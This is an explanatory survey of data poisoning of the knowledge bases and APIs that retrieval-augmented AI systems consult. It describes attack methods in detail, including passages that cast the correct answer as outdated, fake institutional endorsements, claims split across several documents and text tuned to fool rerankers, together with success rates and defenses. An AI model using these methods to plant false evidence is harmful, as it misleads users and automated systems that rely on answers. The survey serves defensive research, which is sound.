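# Data poisoning of the knowledge bases and APIs that feed AI systems

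## What does it mean to poison the data an AI system looks up?

A language model learns from text during training, and its knowledge then stays fixed until developers train it again. Training therefore can't supply this morning's share price or a company's current leave policy, so developers connect models to outside sources such as internal documents, news archives, the open web and price services. When a user asks a question, the system looks up material that seems relevant, and the model uses it to answer. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) lists Bing, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity among the products that work this way.

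In research on AI systems that look up data, data poisoning means placing false or misleading material in a source the system consults. The attacker does not alter the model. For example, if an attacker plants a fabricated report that a company is close to bankruptcy, the system can repeat the claim to an investor who asks about the company's finances, and a trading program that asks the same question can make a trade based on it.

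### One question, step by step

AI systems that look up data usually use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system first retrieves relevant texts and a language model then answers using them. The collection it searches is the knowledge base. Zou and colleagues use the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" as their running example.

Before anyone asks a question, the operator splits the documents into short passages and uses a separate, smaller model to turn each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages about similar things get similar lists. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, used Wikipedia articles cut into about 2.68 million passages of roughly 100 words each. When a question arrives, the system turns it into an embedding too. A component called the retriever scores each passage against the question, often by multiplying the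 two lists number by number and adding up the results (the dot product), and returns the k passages with the highest scores. Zou and colleagues set k to 5 by default, and Korn's basic system used 10.

Real embeddings run to hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to see what happens. Say the question's embedding is (0.9, 0.1). A passage stating that Sam Altman has run OpenAI since 2019 sits at (0.8, 0.3) and scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. A passage about Tim Cook at Apple sits at (0.3, 0.8) and scores 0.35. The Altman passage wins. The system pastes it, along with the question, into the context, which is everything the model gets to read when it writes its answer. With q for the question and D for the documents:

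answer = LLM(q, top-k(q, D))

Now an attacker adds a set of planted documents P, and the formula becomes:

answer = LLM(q, top-k(q, D ∪ P))

*RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) defines poisoning as adding documents to the collection while leaving everything else, including the model and the retriever, unchanged. Suppose a planted passage claims that Tim Cook took over OpenAI in 2024, and its embedding is (0.9, 0.2), which gives it a score of 0.83. If the retriever returns only the top passage (k = 1), the planted passage reaches the model and the true one does not. If it returns the top two (k = 2), the model receives both and has to choose between them.

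A planted document can do two kinds of damage. It adds a false passage to what the model reads, and because the system retrieves a fixed number of passages, k, it may also push a true one out. *TriShieldRAG (2026)*, a study of layered defenses, notes that an attacker with more than k/2 matching documents holds a majority of what the model reads. To succeed, the planted text has to reach the top k and then sway the model. The formula slightly understates the risk because it only accounts for added text, while someone who can edit a wiki page can also delete the true sentence.

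### When the source is an API

Much of the data that AI systems use never goes through a retriever. An agent, a language model that chooses its own steps and calls tools to complete a task, can request a value directly from a service. Many agents do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for calling data sources and tools that others publish. Under the current Model Context Protocol (2026) specification, the agent's software requests a server's list of tools and can then call one of them. In the Model Context Protocol documentation's example of a weather lookup, the software sends the tool's name and a city, and the server returns text.

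That text goes straight into the context. The model uses the returned value to answer the query, so anyone who can replace that value with a false one can change the answer. Here the attacker does not need to outrank other passages. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, simulate this by letting agents run real web searches and rewriting the results before the agents see them, so that a search for Germany's chancellor names a former one, Olaf Scholz. The agent has no obvious sign that anything is wrong, because its question was sensible and the reply is well formed.

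Agents also work in loops, using the result of one step as input to the next, so a false price can feed into a calculation and produce a recommendation that no longer contains the price. The Model Context Protocol specification (2025) requires servers to sanitize their outputs but only recommends that the receiving software validate results before passing them to the model. Checking the format would do little to catch false data, because a reading of 31 degrees for New York is in a valid format whether or not it is correct.

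### Training data, hidden instructions and honest mistakes

The terminology in this area is confusing, and the official definitions make it worse. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reserves "data poisoning" for attacks on the data a model learns from. It classes attacks that change what a model reads at run time as "indirect prompt injection", even if the changed text contains no instruction. Retrieval researchers mostly use the terms differently, with good reason, because the distinctions matter to anyone trying to fix the problem.

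Poisoned training data leaves a false belief or hidden trigger in the model's parameters, and removing it may require retraining. A planted document stays in the source the system looks up, so deleting it makes the next lookup clean unless the system has kept a copy. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation (2026)* counts poisoned agent memory as the same kind of attack and points out that such content can persist across sessions. Developers also collect training text from the open web, so a page planted there to mislead a search tool may end up in a later model's training data.

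Prompt injection means hiding instructions to the model in text it reads. It works because, as NIST explains, language models receive data and instructions through one channel, with nothing to mark which is which. A planted document in the narrower sense contains false evidence but no instructions, so a model can reason correctly from it and still get the wrong answer. A filter that searches for commands may catch an injection, but a false sentence about who runs OpenAI looks like a true one.

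Some attacks fall between a false factual claim and an instruction. Korn tested planted passages that state the false answer and add that the many sources giving the other answer are out of date. That addition is worded as a factual claim, but it is close to an instruction because it is effectively advice to the model about which sources to believe.

An AI system can also retrieve false information that nobody planted to mislead it. Google's AI Overviews once recommended putting glue in pizza sauce because it had found an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) cites the episode as a warning. If someone had posted the joke hoping that Google would repeat it, every step from the retriever onward would have run in the same way.

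Documents that used to be true are probably the most common case. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 points in medicine, law, software and platform policy on which the accepted answer has reversed. They gave models a genuine but outdated source on questions the models had answered correctly unaided. Under a neutral prompt, the old document overturned 30% of the correct answers from Meta's open model, Llama, and 37% from Alibaba's Qwen. When the prompt told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. An outdated document differs from an attack in intent, which a retriever cannot score.

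*Factual Yet One-Sided (2026)* studies attackers who plant documents that argue one side without making any false statements. Fact-checking can't catch these documents because they contain no errors. Planting them still seems to count as poisoning, since the aim and the route are the same as in other poisoning attacks, but this makes poisoning harder to distinguish from ordinary advocacy. A company does something similar, and legal, when it publishes twenty favorable and accurate articles about its own product.

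### Who can write to the sources

*DenialRAG (2026)* describes a RAG system in which the operator controls the retriever, the model and the model's standing instructions. The operator does not fully control the documents, because editors, indexing services, outside parties and employees all contribute to them. The people who might plant poisoned data fall roughly into four groups.

| Who | Where they can write | What they need | What they can't do |
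|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Forums, wikis, their own websites, paid press-release wires | An account, a domain name or a fee | Decide what a search engine returns, or stop moderators from deleting the text |
| Insiders | Company wikis, shared drives | Ordinary editing rights | Change the retriever or the model with those rights |
| Suppliers | Price feeds, news APIs, MCP servers | A customer who has connected to them | Control the agent's other sources, or what it does with the value |
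| Intruders | Any of these, including records that nobody else may edit | A stolen password or a software flaw | Count on keeping access once the owner notices |

The easiest way to poison this data is through channels open to the public. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who only posts a comment or edits an article, and who can run searches to see which pages keep coming up. Poisoning news data is even easier. Lu and Zhang (2026) point out in *The Corroboration Illusion* that the crawlers behind news archives and commercial news APIs collect from tens of thousands of domains without vetting the sites. Their attacker only has to publish articles and never sees the questions the AI system is asked.

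*TriShieldRAG* observes that FAISS, a widely used library for searching embeddings, does not record who owns a document or who may change it. The surrounding system has to enforce permissions, which benefits insiders because an employee with a legitimate login already passes those checks.

In theory, suppliers are in the strongest position because they set the returned value directly. They also see the request, so they could in principle give one customer a false figure and everyone else the true one, which no forum poster can do. One group can also pass on data that another has poisoned, as when an honest supplier's news API returns an article that a member of the public planted in one of its sources.

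Most laboratory experiments give the attacker write access from the start. Zhang and colleagues rightly call that assumption often unrealistic for proprietary or curated collections. *ToxicRAG (2026)*, for example, explicitly treats whether any real deployment grants such access as outside its scope. These experiments show what happens once a poisoned document is in the collection. The chance of it getting in depends on the source, and may be low for a well-run internal database.

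### Attack success rates, and answers that change by chance

Studies usually report their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the planted material changes the output, as the study defines it. Suppose a researcher plants one false passage for each of 100 questions. The retriever picks up 60 of them, and the system gives the attacker's answer to 30 questions. The study could legitimately report a rate of 30%, counting all the questions, or 50%, counting only the 60 for which the model received the planted text.

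Korn reports measured attack success rates for a basic RAG system on 921 questions, with one naturally worded false passage per question. The attack succeeded on 32.8% of all questions and on 52.1% of those where the retriever returned the false passage. Counting only questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack, the rate was 30.7%, and applying both restrictions gave 49.3%. The 32.8% figure is the useful one for an operator estimating overall exposure, while the 49.3% figure shows how easily the model is misled by what it reads.

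Definitions of a successful attack vary even more. Arzanipour and colleagues' formal definition is met once the retriever returns a planted document, whatever the model then writes. Zou and colleagues require the attacker's answer to appear somewhere in the response, which a program can check by matching text. When they read the responses themselves, one success rate for GPT-4 fell from 97% to 92%. Korn also requires that the correct answer be missing. For agents that analyze databases, *Data Agents Under Attack (2026)* counts an attempt to mislead as successful if the reported figure is within 10% of the target. Yang and colleagues measure how often an agent repeats a false value and, separately, how often it does so on questions it answers correctly without the tool. The second measure is better evidence of harm, because an agent that doesn't know the answer has little choice but to rely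 on its source.

Repeated tries also inflate success rates. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks (2026)* gives an example in which a 1% chance per try becomes about 60% over 90 tries, although the attack is no better. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a published comparison in which one method got 392 tries per request and the other got one. They also show that an automatic judge with 80% accuracy can score two equally vulnerable systems at 60% and 46% if it tends to make different kinds of mistakes on each. Both papers are about jailbreaks, attempts to get a model to break its safety rules, but the arithmetic is the same for planted documents.

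Finally, measuring the effect of poisoning requires a baseline, because a language model's answers can vary randomly. Lu and Zhang ran a forecasting system twice on the same questions with nothing planted, and 12% of its forecasts crossed the 50% line between runs. They then added five balanced articles per question as a placebo, and 30% of the forecasts that had been below the line moved above it. With five articles slanted toward "yes", 74% did, so only 44 of those 74 percentage points come from the slant.

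For factual questions the baseline is far lower, because a system rarely gives one particular wrong answer by chance. When Zou and colleagues planted passages containing only the question, the attacker's answer came up 2% to 6% of the time. Even without an attack, their systems answered only 70% to 83% of the target questions correctly, so some attacks counted as successes replaced one wrong answer with another. An attack success rate of 20% would be a real effect on those questions, but on Lu and Zhang's forecasts it would be lower than the placebo's rate.

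## How does a planted document get retrieved and change the answer?

Zou and colleagues formalized the two conditions for a successful attack. The planted texts must be among the top k results retrieved, and they must influence the model's answer. Most later attacks try to meet one or both conditions with fewer or less conspicuous texts.

### The two conditions

Let s(q, t) be the similarity score between a question q and a text t, and let s_k(q, D) be the score of the k-th best genuine text in the knowledge base D. A planted text p meets the retrieval condition if it lands in the top k. For a single planted text, that means:

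s(q, p) > s_k(q, D)

The generation condition concerns what the model does with the text. With r for the attacker's answer:

LLM(q, {p}) = r

So the model must give the attacker's answer when the planted text is the only thing it reads. This is a simplification, because a real system's model usually reads p alongside other texts. Zou and colleagues reason that a text that works alone is more likely to work alongside others. That is plausible but not guaranteed, and most of the argument over these attacks is about how much less effective a planted text becomes when the model also reads other texts.

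In the example about OpenAI's CEO, suppose k = 5 and the five best genuine texts score 0.82, 0.79, 0.74, 0.71 and 0.68. A planted text that scores 0.66 never reaches the model, however persuasive it is. If it scores 0.76, it ranks third and replaces the genuine text that scored 0.68.

| Place | Nothing planted | One planted text | Five planted texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | genuine, 0.82 | genuine, 0.82 | planted, 0.90 |
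| 2 | genuine, 0.79 | genuine, 0.79 | planted, 0.88 |
| 3 | genuine, 0.74 | planted, 0.76 | planted, 0.87 |
| 4 | genuine, 0.71 | genuine, 0.74 | planted, 0.85 |
| 5 | genuine, 0.68 | genuine, 0.71 | planted, 0.84 |

Filling all five places is harder than taking one. To take one place, the attacker's best text only has to score above 0.68. To take a second, the second-best text has to score above 0.71, and to take a third, the third-best has to score above 0.74. To fill all five, the fifth-best has to score above the top genuine text, which is at 0.82.

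The size of the knowledge base hardly matters, because a planted text only has to outscore the fifth-best passage to be retrieved. Ten million passages about gardening won't keep out a planted text about OpenAI, since they score too low on a question about OpenAI to compete with it.

### Five planted texts per question

Zou and colleagues tested their attack, PoisonedRAG, on three standard question sets, each with its own knowledge base. Natural Questions (2.7 million texts) and HotpotQA (5.2 million) draw on Wikipedia, and HotpotQA's questions require facts from more than one article. MS-MARCO (8.8 million) draws on web pages. For each of 100 questions per set, the researchers used GPT-4 to generate a wrong answer and five short passages supporting it. The attacker could not see the knowledge base, the retriever or the model that would answer. Because retrievers select text similar to the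 question, the researchers included the question in each passage.

With Google's PaLM 2 answering, the attack succeeded on 97% of the Natural Questions items, 99% of HotpotQA and 91% of MS-MARCO. Across eight models, success rates ranged from 88% to 99%. Planted texts took up between 89% and 100% of the five retrieved passages. When the researchers tested the same questions on a Wikipedia collection of 21 million passages, the success rate stayed between 94% and 100%.

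Their comparisons show that an attack needs both conditions. Strings designed to break a model's safety rules never reached the top five, and succeeded 1% or 2% of the time. Passages containing only the question always reached the top five but still failed. False passages that did not include the question are more worrying. On Natural Questions they took 48% of the top-five places and still succeeded 69% of the time, and on HotpotQA they succeeded every time. Ordinary misinformation that happens to be on topic can therefore have much the same effect as a deliberate attack.

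Giving the attacker full access to the retriever's parameters made little difference (97%, 94% and 90% on the three sets), so keeping the retriever secret offers little protection. The researchers also asked 1,000 unrelated questions. The retriever returned a planted text for 0.3% of them and no answers changed, so an operator who tracks overall accuracy would see nothing wrong.

A 97% success rate is a poor measure of how models weigh conflicting evidence, though. If the attacker plants five texts and the system retrieves five, the model has almost nothing genuine to read. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, and add that planting five texts takes more effort and is easier to notice. They checked the top five texts for 50 items from Natural Questions with nothing planted. For most items, fewer than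 three of the five supported the correct answer, so five planted texts would outnumber them.

I think the objection is right, but the count also cuts the other way.

A single planted text usually competes with one or two passages that give the right answer, not with four. Zou and colleagues found that the attack's success rate falls once the system retrieves more than five texts, but slowly. On HotpotQA, five planted texts among fifty still produced the attacker's answer 41% of the time.

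### One planted text against genuine ones

When Zhang, Chen and colleagues limited PoisonedRAG to one planted text instead of five, its success rate on Natural Questions dropped to between 52% and 69%, depending on the model. Planting five texts had therefore inflated the original figure, but a single false passage still worked more than half the time.

Their own attack, CorruptRAG, recovers most of the loss with a single text that presents the correct answer as outdated and the attacker's answer as current. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time with a blunt version of the text and 95% with a version that a language model had rewritten as normal prose. Rates for three other OpenAI models ranged from 85% to 94%. Retrieving 30 texts instead of five made little difference. The text contains no explicit command, and a detector that caught 95% of direct prompt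 injections caught only 10% of CorruptRAG's texts.

*One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a different attack, called AuthChain. The planted text covers every person, place and relation in the question, so it looks like a complete answer beside genuine passages that each contain only part of one. It also cites a recent endorsement from a suitable institution. Averaged over six models, the attack succeeded on 87% of HotpotQA questions, 82% of MS-MARCO and 78% of Natural Questions. A single PoisonedRAG text averaged between 45% and 60% in the same tests.

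*ToxicRAG* combines the two ideas in an invented history. The planted text acknowledges the old answer, describes events that supposedly overturned it, and names several bodies that now accept the new one. The attack succeeded 86% to 91% of the time on Natural Questions, 74% to 80% on HotpotQA and 61% to 63% on MS-MARCO. These figures are weaker evidence than they look because the models were small (4 to 8 billion parameters) and each figure comes from one run. The Natural Questions collection also held only 115 to 127 genuine passages alongside 100 planted ones, so it barely tested retrieval.

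The results in *ToxicRAG* suggest that once a planted text is among the top five retrieved, its wording matters more than its rank. On Natural Questions, a planted text ranked first for 90% of questions under PoisonedRAG and 47% under ToxicRAG. But when Llama 3 generated the answers, PoisonedRAG succeeded 32% of the time and ToxicRAG 88%.

*DenialRAG* tests planted documents that name the correct answer and argue that it is wrong. The attack worked on cheaper models, succeeding 86% to 94% of the time on the small open model Mistral-7B. Removing the denial lowered success by an average of 17 percentage points across four models. Earlier attackers had mostly avoided naming the correct answer, presumably because doing so might remind the model of it.

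Reported success rates tend to be highest in the paper that introduces the attack. With GPT-4o on Natural Questions, the rewritten version of CorruptRAG scored 85% in its own paper and 44% in *DenialRAG*'s retest, while AuthChain fell from 81% to 51%. Part of the gap arises because *DenialRAG* kept only questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack. *ToxicRAG* also retested the blunt version of CorruptRAG and reported 47% to 58%, using smaller models and a language model as judge instead of text matching. For GPT-4o, *DenialRAG*'s retest seems the better guide, because none of the five single-text attacks it compared got above 55% on Natural Questions, though 44% and 51% are still very high failure rates for one short document.

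### Why "out of date" can work better than "wrong"

Suppose a planted text says that Tim Cook runs OpenAI, while the genuine texts name Sam Altman. Every genuine text counts against the planted one. But if the planted text says that Cook took over last week, a reader would expect older texts to name Altman, so they no longer count against it.

A little probability makes the difference clear. Let L be the chance that a genuine text names Altman if Cook is really the CEO, divided by the chance that it names Altman if Altman is. After reading n independent texts that name Altman:

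odds on Cook = starting odds × Lⁿ

If the planted text is a plain contradiction of the genuine ones, L might be 1/3, so three genuine texts cut the odds on Cook by a factor of 27. But if the claim is that the change happened last week, older texts would name Altman whether or not it is true, so L is 1 and no number of them changes the odds. Language models don't actually do this calculation, but it shows why a claim about timing is hard to reject using only the evidence in the context.

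The experiments fit this account reasonably well. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues made more correct evidence available to the model, the success rate of a single PoisonedRAG text fell from 69% to 14%. The rates for CorruptRAG's two versions fell less, from 97% to 80% and from 95% to 81%.

Chang and colleagues ran a more controlled test on 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without looking anything up. They replaced the correct answer in a genuine document with a false one, then made a second version that added an institutional endorsement and a recent date. When half the documents given to GPT-4o were correct, the plain version succeeded 18% of the time and the endorsed version 56%. When three quarters were correct, the plain version's success rate fell to 2.5%, but the endorsed version's was still 46%. The test can't separate the effect of the date from that of the endorsement, but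 it does show that a false document can change the answer even when correct documents outnumber it.

The model's memory is another possible check. *DenialRAG* suggests that a stronger model can reject a flat denial by comparing it with what it learned in training, but can't check claims about later events this way. On GPT-5.5, CorruptRAG succeeded on 69% to 91% of questions and DenialRAG on 31% to 44%, depending on the question set. Across the four models the study classes as frontier, CorruptRAG averaged 65% and DenialRAG 53%.

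That advantage did not hold on the four cheaper models, where denial did better, at 84% against 77%. Within the frontier group, CorruptRAG led only on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, while denial did as well or better on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-flash. The explanation about memory is an interpretation of the results that the study did not test separately.

Many of the benchmark questions are about facts that can't go out of date, such as *DenialRAG*'s example of the number of episodes in a television season that ended in 2016. A system that first checked whether a fact could have changed would have reason to reject a claimed update to one of these. The check wouldn't help with share prices, regulations or the names of chief executives, which are the things people most need to look up.

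### What splitting and rewording do to an attack

In most of these experiments, the planted text enters the knowledge base whole, as a single passage. When a real system splits a longer document, the attacker doesn't know where the cuts will fall. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confundo* that a cut through the middle of a planted text can separate the part that resembles the question from the part that gives the false answer, so that neither piece meets both conditions.

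Longer planted texts are therefore more likely to be split. If a system cuts documents every L words and a planted text of m words sits at a random point, the chance that a cut falls inside it is about (m − 1)/L, up to a maximum of 1. Hu and colleagues used passages of 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. AuthChain's texts averaged 115 words in their tests, so a cut was practically certain. A 31-word text would stay whole about 70% of the time.

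Their own planted texts average 31 words. They trained a small language model to write texts that still work after a cut, without access to the target system. On questions about the Harry Potter books, with Llama 3 answering, this attack succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 54% for AuthChain, the best earlier attack. Larger passages slightly weaken the new attack, because the surrounding text dilutes the planted text, but they help some of the older attacks, and no passage size is safe against all of them.

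Attackers also can't count on users to ask a question in the expected words, and the studies disagree about how much rewording weakens an attack. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the questions, their five-text attack lost between 6 and 12 percentage points. AuthChain never lost more than six points in its own paper. Hu and colleagues found that earlier attacks lost 40% to 50%, while their own lost 7%. Their set-up probably explains much of the disagreement. Their system split documents into passages beforehand and gave the model only three, so a small drop in similarity could more easily keep a planted text from being retrieved.

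Earlier conversation also seems to weaken the attack. When Chang and colleagues placed three rounds of related discussion before the target question, AuthChain's success rate with GPT-3.5 fell from 74–90% to 54–61%. They suggest that the earlier discussion supports the correct answer.

### What a reranker removes

Many production systems add a second filter, called a reranker, because the retriever's comparison of separate embeddings is fast but crude. The reranker reads the question together with each candidate passage, scores each pair, and passes only the best candidates to the model. It is too slow to run on millions of passages, so it runs only on the retriever's short list.

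In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained rerankers on ordinary documents, with no examples of attacks, and found that the rerankers stopped most existing attacks. The figures below are attack success rates on Natural Questions with Llama 3 answering.

| Attack | No reranker | MiniLM reranker | Electra reranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 67% | 2% | 5% |
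| CorruptRAG, blunt version | 86% | 3% | 7% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten version | 85% | 27% | 27% |
| PoisonedRAG | 73% | 35% | 32% |
| False passage without the question | 37% | 28% | 30% |

Most of these attacks rely on a copy of the question to get retrieved. The defense in the last row, from Yang, Liang and colleagues, removes that advantage by attaching the question to every candidate before the reranker scores them. The reranker can then judge the remaining text on its relevance and coherence. A blunt claim about outdated sources scores badly, but a fluent false passage looks much like a fluent true one, and the attacks that survive best end up at around 30%. Accuracy without an attack also rose, from 33% to between 37% and 41%.

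Hu and colleagues found almost no benefit from reranking. Their attack still succeeded 78% of the time, and the AuthChain attack 55%. They used a ready-made reranker without training it on the target system's documents, and they attribute the small effect to passage order, which rarely changes the answer. That explanation makes sense if the model still receives the same passages, because a reranker protects the system only when it drops the planted text from the list.

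The protection isn't permanent either. Yang, Liang and colleagues later designed an attack on rerankers that imitates the style they favor. If the attacker has a copy of the reranker, the attack also changes about 1% of the document's characters to raise its score. The researchers report that the attack works even with a single planted document.

### A false claim in several pieces

All the attacks so far put the whole false claim in each planted text, so a careful editor who read one might spot it. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and Praça, 2026) instead spreads a claim across five documents. By default, about 80% of each document is harmless material on the topic. The rest nudges the reader toward the false answer, for example by stressing a misleading detail or treating a false premise as background. Only some of the documents need to mention the answer.

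They tested 108 configurations, covering two question sets, three kinds of retriever, three values of k (the number of texts retrieved), three arrangements of databases and two models. The attack grew stronger as k increased, because more of the pieces reached the model together. Poisoning a second database also strengthened the attack, while better retrievers and additional clean databases weakened it.

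This complicates the usual advice to retrieve more evidence. A larger k dilutes a fixed number of strong planted texts, as it did for PoisonedRAG, but it can also bring together weak ones that would have little effect separately. Pereira and colleagues tested only k values of 2, 3 and 5, so their results don't show whether the effect continues at 20 or 50, where genuine texts might dilute the planted ones again.

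Their evidence that the documents are hard to spot is also limited. They measured visibility with their own score, which gives points for signs such as stating the false answer, claiming authority or repeating words from the question. An attack that avoids those signs will almost automatically rate as hard to spot, but a human editor might still notice that five new documents all favor the same answer.

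## Do stronger models and more elaborate systems resist planted documents?

Most of the attacks above were tested on a plain system that retrieves once and answers once. Korn also tried CorruptRAG, the attack that presents the correct answer as out of date, on three more elaborate designs using the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. It succeeded on 81.9% of questions with the plain system and 24.4% with the most resistant design. Switching to a stronger model is a less reliable defense, and some newer models do worse than older ones.

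### Four designs around one model

Korn's 921 questions come from Natural Questions. For each question, the retriever's top ten passages already included a correct source, so every system had true evidence to counter the single planted document.

The plain system calls the model once, with those ten passages. The agent has one tool for searching the collection and another for opening a document, and it decides when to stop. A second search in different words may find more passages that contradict the planted one.

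The debate design, MADAM-RAG, gives each of the ten passages to a separate copy of the model. Each copy proposes an answer and may revise it after receiving the others' answers. A final model call then combines the results. Only one copy receives the planted document, so in principle the other nine can outvote it.

The recursive design is meant to handle more text than fits in one context window. Korn retrieved 100 passages per question and added all the remaining passages from the same Wikipedia articles, typically about 2,600 in total. The model writes short programs to search and compare these passages, and calls itself on the parts that look useful.

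One question was who has won the most Gold Gloves, a baseball fielding award, at shortstop. The correct answer is Ozzie Smith, but the planted document named Omar Vizquel. The plain system answered Vizquel and repeated the document's claim about the latest data. The agent answered Smith and noted that one document disagreed. The recursive system simply answered Smith, while the debate system listed both men as correct.

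The attack columns below cover only questions that the design answered correctly before the attack and for which the planted document reached it.

| Design | Accuracy with nothing planted | Attack success, plain false passage | Attack success, CorruptRAG | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% | 6 seconds |
| Agent | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% | 11 seconds |
| Debate | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% | 337 seconds |
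| Recursive | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% | 80 seconds |

The agent does about as well as the recursive design against a plain false passage, and it costs roughly a tenth of a cent per question, compared with six cents. Across all 921 questions, the agent fails less often, at 11.4% against 18.7%. The recursive design picked up the false passage 94.5% of the time, compared with about 61.5% for the other designs, because it gathers so much text.

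Korn can't say why the recursive design does best against CorruptRAG. Comparing passages with a program may be a better way to reason about conflicts, or one false passage among 2,600 may have less influence than one among ten. Giving the plain system the same text would help settle the question, but about 90% of these collections are too big for GPT-5-mini's context.

### Wrong answers and undecided ones

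Korn's success rate includes answers that name both candidates without choosing, which changes how the results look. This is what each design did with all 921 questions under CorruptRAG:

| Design | Correct | Both answers, no choice | No answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 16.5% | 10.9% | 0.1% | 72.6% |
| Agent | 51.5% | 18.2% | 1.0% | 29.3% |
| Debate | 26.8% | 52.2% | 19.4% | 1.5% |
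| Recursive | 69.1% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 29.2% |

The agent and the recursive design gave wrong answers equally often, but the recursive design had the advantage of rarely leaving a question undecided. How much that matters depends on whether a person or a program receives the answer. A person who sees two names can check them, but a program that needs one name may take the first.

The debate system rarely committed to any answer, and almost never to the false one. Even with nothing planted, it failed to settle on an answer for 41.4% of questions. Korn rebuilt the system with a different model, and it performed far below the originally published results, so these figures are weak evidence about debate as a method.

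An automatic judge sorted the answers, and its labels matched human labels on 86.5% of a sample of 384. It was much less reliable at spotting correct answers that also flagged the bad document, because only about 48.5% of the answers it put in that category belonged there. It put 21.6% of the debate system's answers and 7.5% of the plain system's in that category, so the true figures are probably nearer 10% and 4%. It also put 17% of the debate system's answers there when no document had been planted.

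The study covers only one model, GPT-5-mini, and short factual questions, many of which the model could probably answer from memory. The attacker also did not adapt the document to each design, though an attacker who knew that a system used debate could write a document to persuade the debaters.

### Is it the retrieval or the wording?

CorruptRAG's text is more persuasive than a plain false passage, and it is also easier to retrieve because it includes the question. To separate these two advantages, Korn compared success rates only on questions for which both kinds of planted document were retrieved. Any difference on those questions must come from persuasiveness, and Korn attributes the rest of the overall gap to retrieval.

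| Design | Overall gap (points) | Wording | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50.2 | 32.2 | 18.0 |
| Agent | 34.5 | 30.2 | 4.3 |
| Debate | 17.7 | −1.8 | 19.5 |
| Recursive | 8.4 | 8.2 | 0.2 |

Korn concludes that wording accounts for most of the gap in three of the four designs. For the plain system, that conclusion depends on which effect is subtracted first. If the retriever had returned CorruptRAG's text only as often as the plain passage, on about 61.5% of questions, the 32-point advantage in wording would have accounted for about 20 points overall, leaving 30 for retrieval. The two effects multiply, so neither has a fixed share.

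The more solid finding is that once a planted document reaches the plain system or the agent, persuasive wording raises its success rate by about 30 percentage points. Searching again helps when the false passage is simply counted as one more source, but much less when the passage explains why the others disagree, and not at all when there is only one source, such as a single price API.

Wording made no measurable difference in the debate. Korn suggests that the exchange between copies filters out persuasive language. Another possible reason is that the copy reading the planted document starts with no other passages, so the document has nothing to discredit yet.

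### Other ways to build the system

Other studies found less benefit from more elaborate systems. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested thirteen attacks and seven defenses. Seven of the attacks are designed to produce a chosen false answer, and six to make the system refuse to answer. With GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, the rewritten version of the CorruptRAG attack succeeded 88% of the time against a plain system. It succeeded between 83% and 89% of the time against three of six more elaborate designs, 73% and 63% against two others, and 12% against the last.

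IRCoT, one of the designs that barely helped, searches repeatedly, much like Korn's agent. But it stops as soon as its draft contains an answer, and a planted document supplies one immediately. IRCoT also faced a harsher test, because planted texts took nearly all of the top five places, whereas Korn's attacker had one text among ten.

FLARE, the design with the 12% result, answers from the model's memory and searches only when the model assigns its own answer a low probability, so it resists planted documents mostly by not reading them. Its accuracy under the false-answer attacks was 64% to 68%, compared with 82% for the plain system with nothing planted.

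*Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026) varied the parts of a plain system instead. The study ran 432 configurations on 100 matched pairs of questions from HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, then used regression to estimate how much each choice mattered. Compared with a retriever that matches keywords, one based on embeddings lowered attack success by about 7 percentage points on average, and one that follows links between related documents by 14. Both helped more on MS-MARCO than on HotpotQA.

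Adding a second, clean copy of the database lowered attack success by about 4 points. If the attacker had poisoned the second copy too, success rose by about 2 points. A duplicate contains no new evidence, so the clean copy presumably helps by giving true passages more chances to rank among the top results. An independent source might help more, but the study didn't test one.

The choice of model had the largest effect. Attack success was about 17 points higher with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b than with Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which more often declined to answer. Pereira and colleagues tested only two models, so they can't show whether Scout's tendency to decline explains the difference.

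### Noticing a conflict and acting on it

*Detecting Is Not Resolving* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that spots a contradiction gives safer advice. The study used six scripted conversations about health, finance, the environment and technical safety. Each had four turns: a general question, a follow-up, a request to reconcile conflicting evidence, and a request for a recommendation. The system retrieved five documents at every turn and kept the earlier ones in the context. The researchers made 30% of the collection misleading and varied when the misleading documents appeared.

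Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B acknowledged the conflict most often, in 51% of conversations, and an automatic judge rated 67% of its final recommendations dangerous. Mistral-7B acknowledged it in only 12% and had the lowest rate of dangerous recommendations, 18%. In a typical failure, the model noted the conflicting evidence but recommended the unsafe action anyway.

Those percentages are poorly measured. The researchers detected acknowledgment by searching for keywords, and "however" alone accounted for 41% to 68% of the hits. The judge, a small model, often marked a response as dangerous just because it discussed a risk. Human raters put Qwen2.5-7B's danger rate at 15%.

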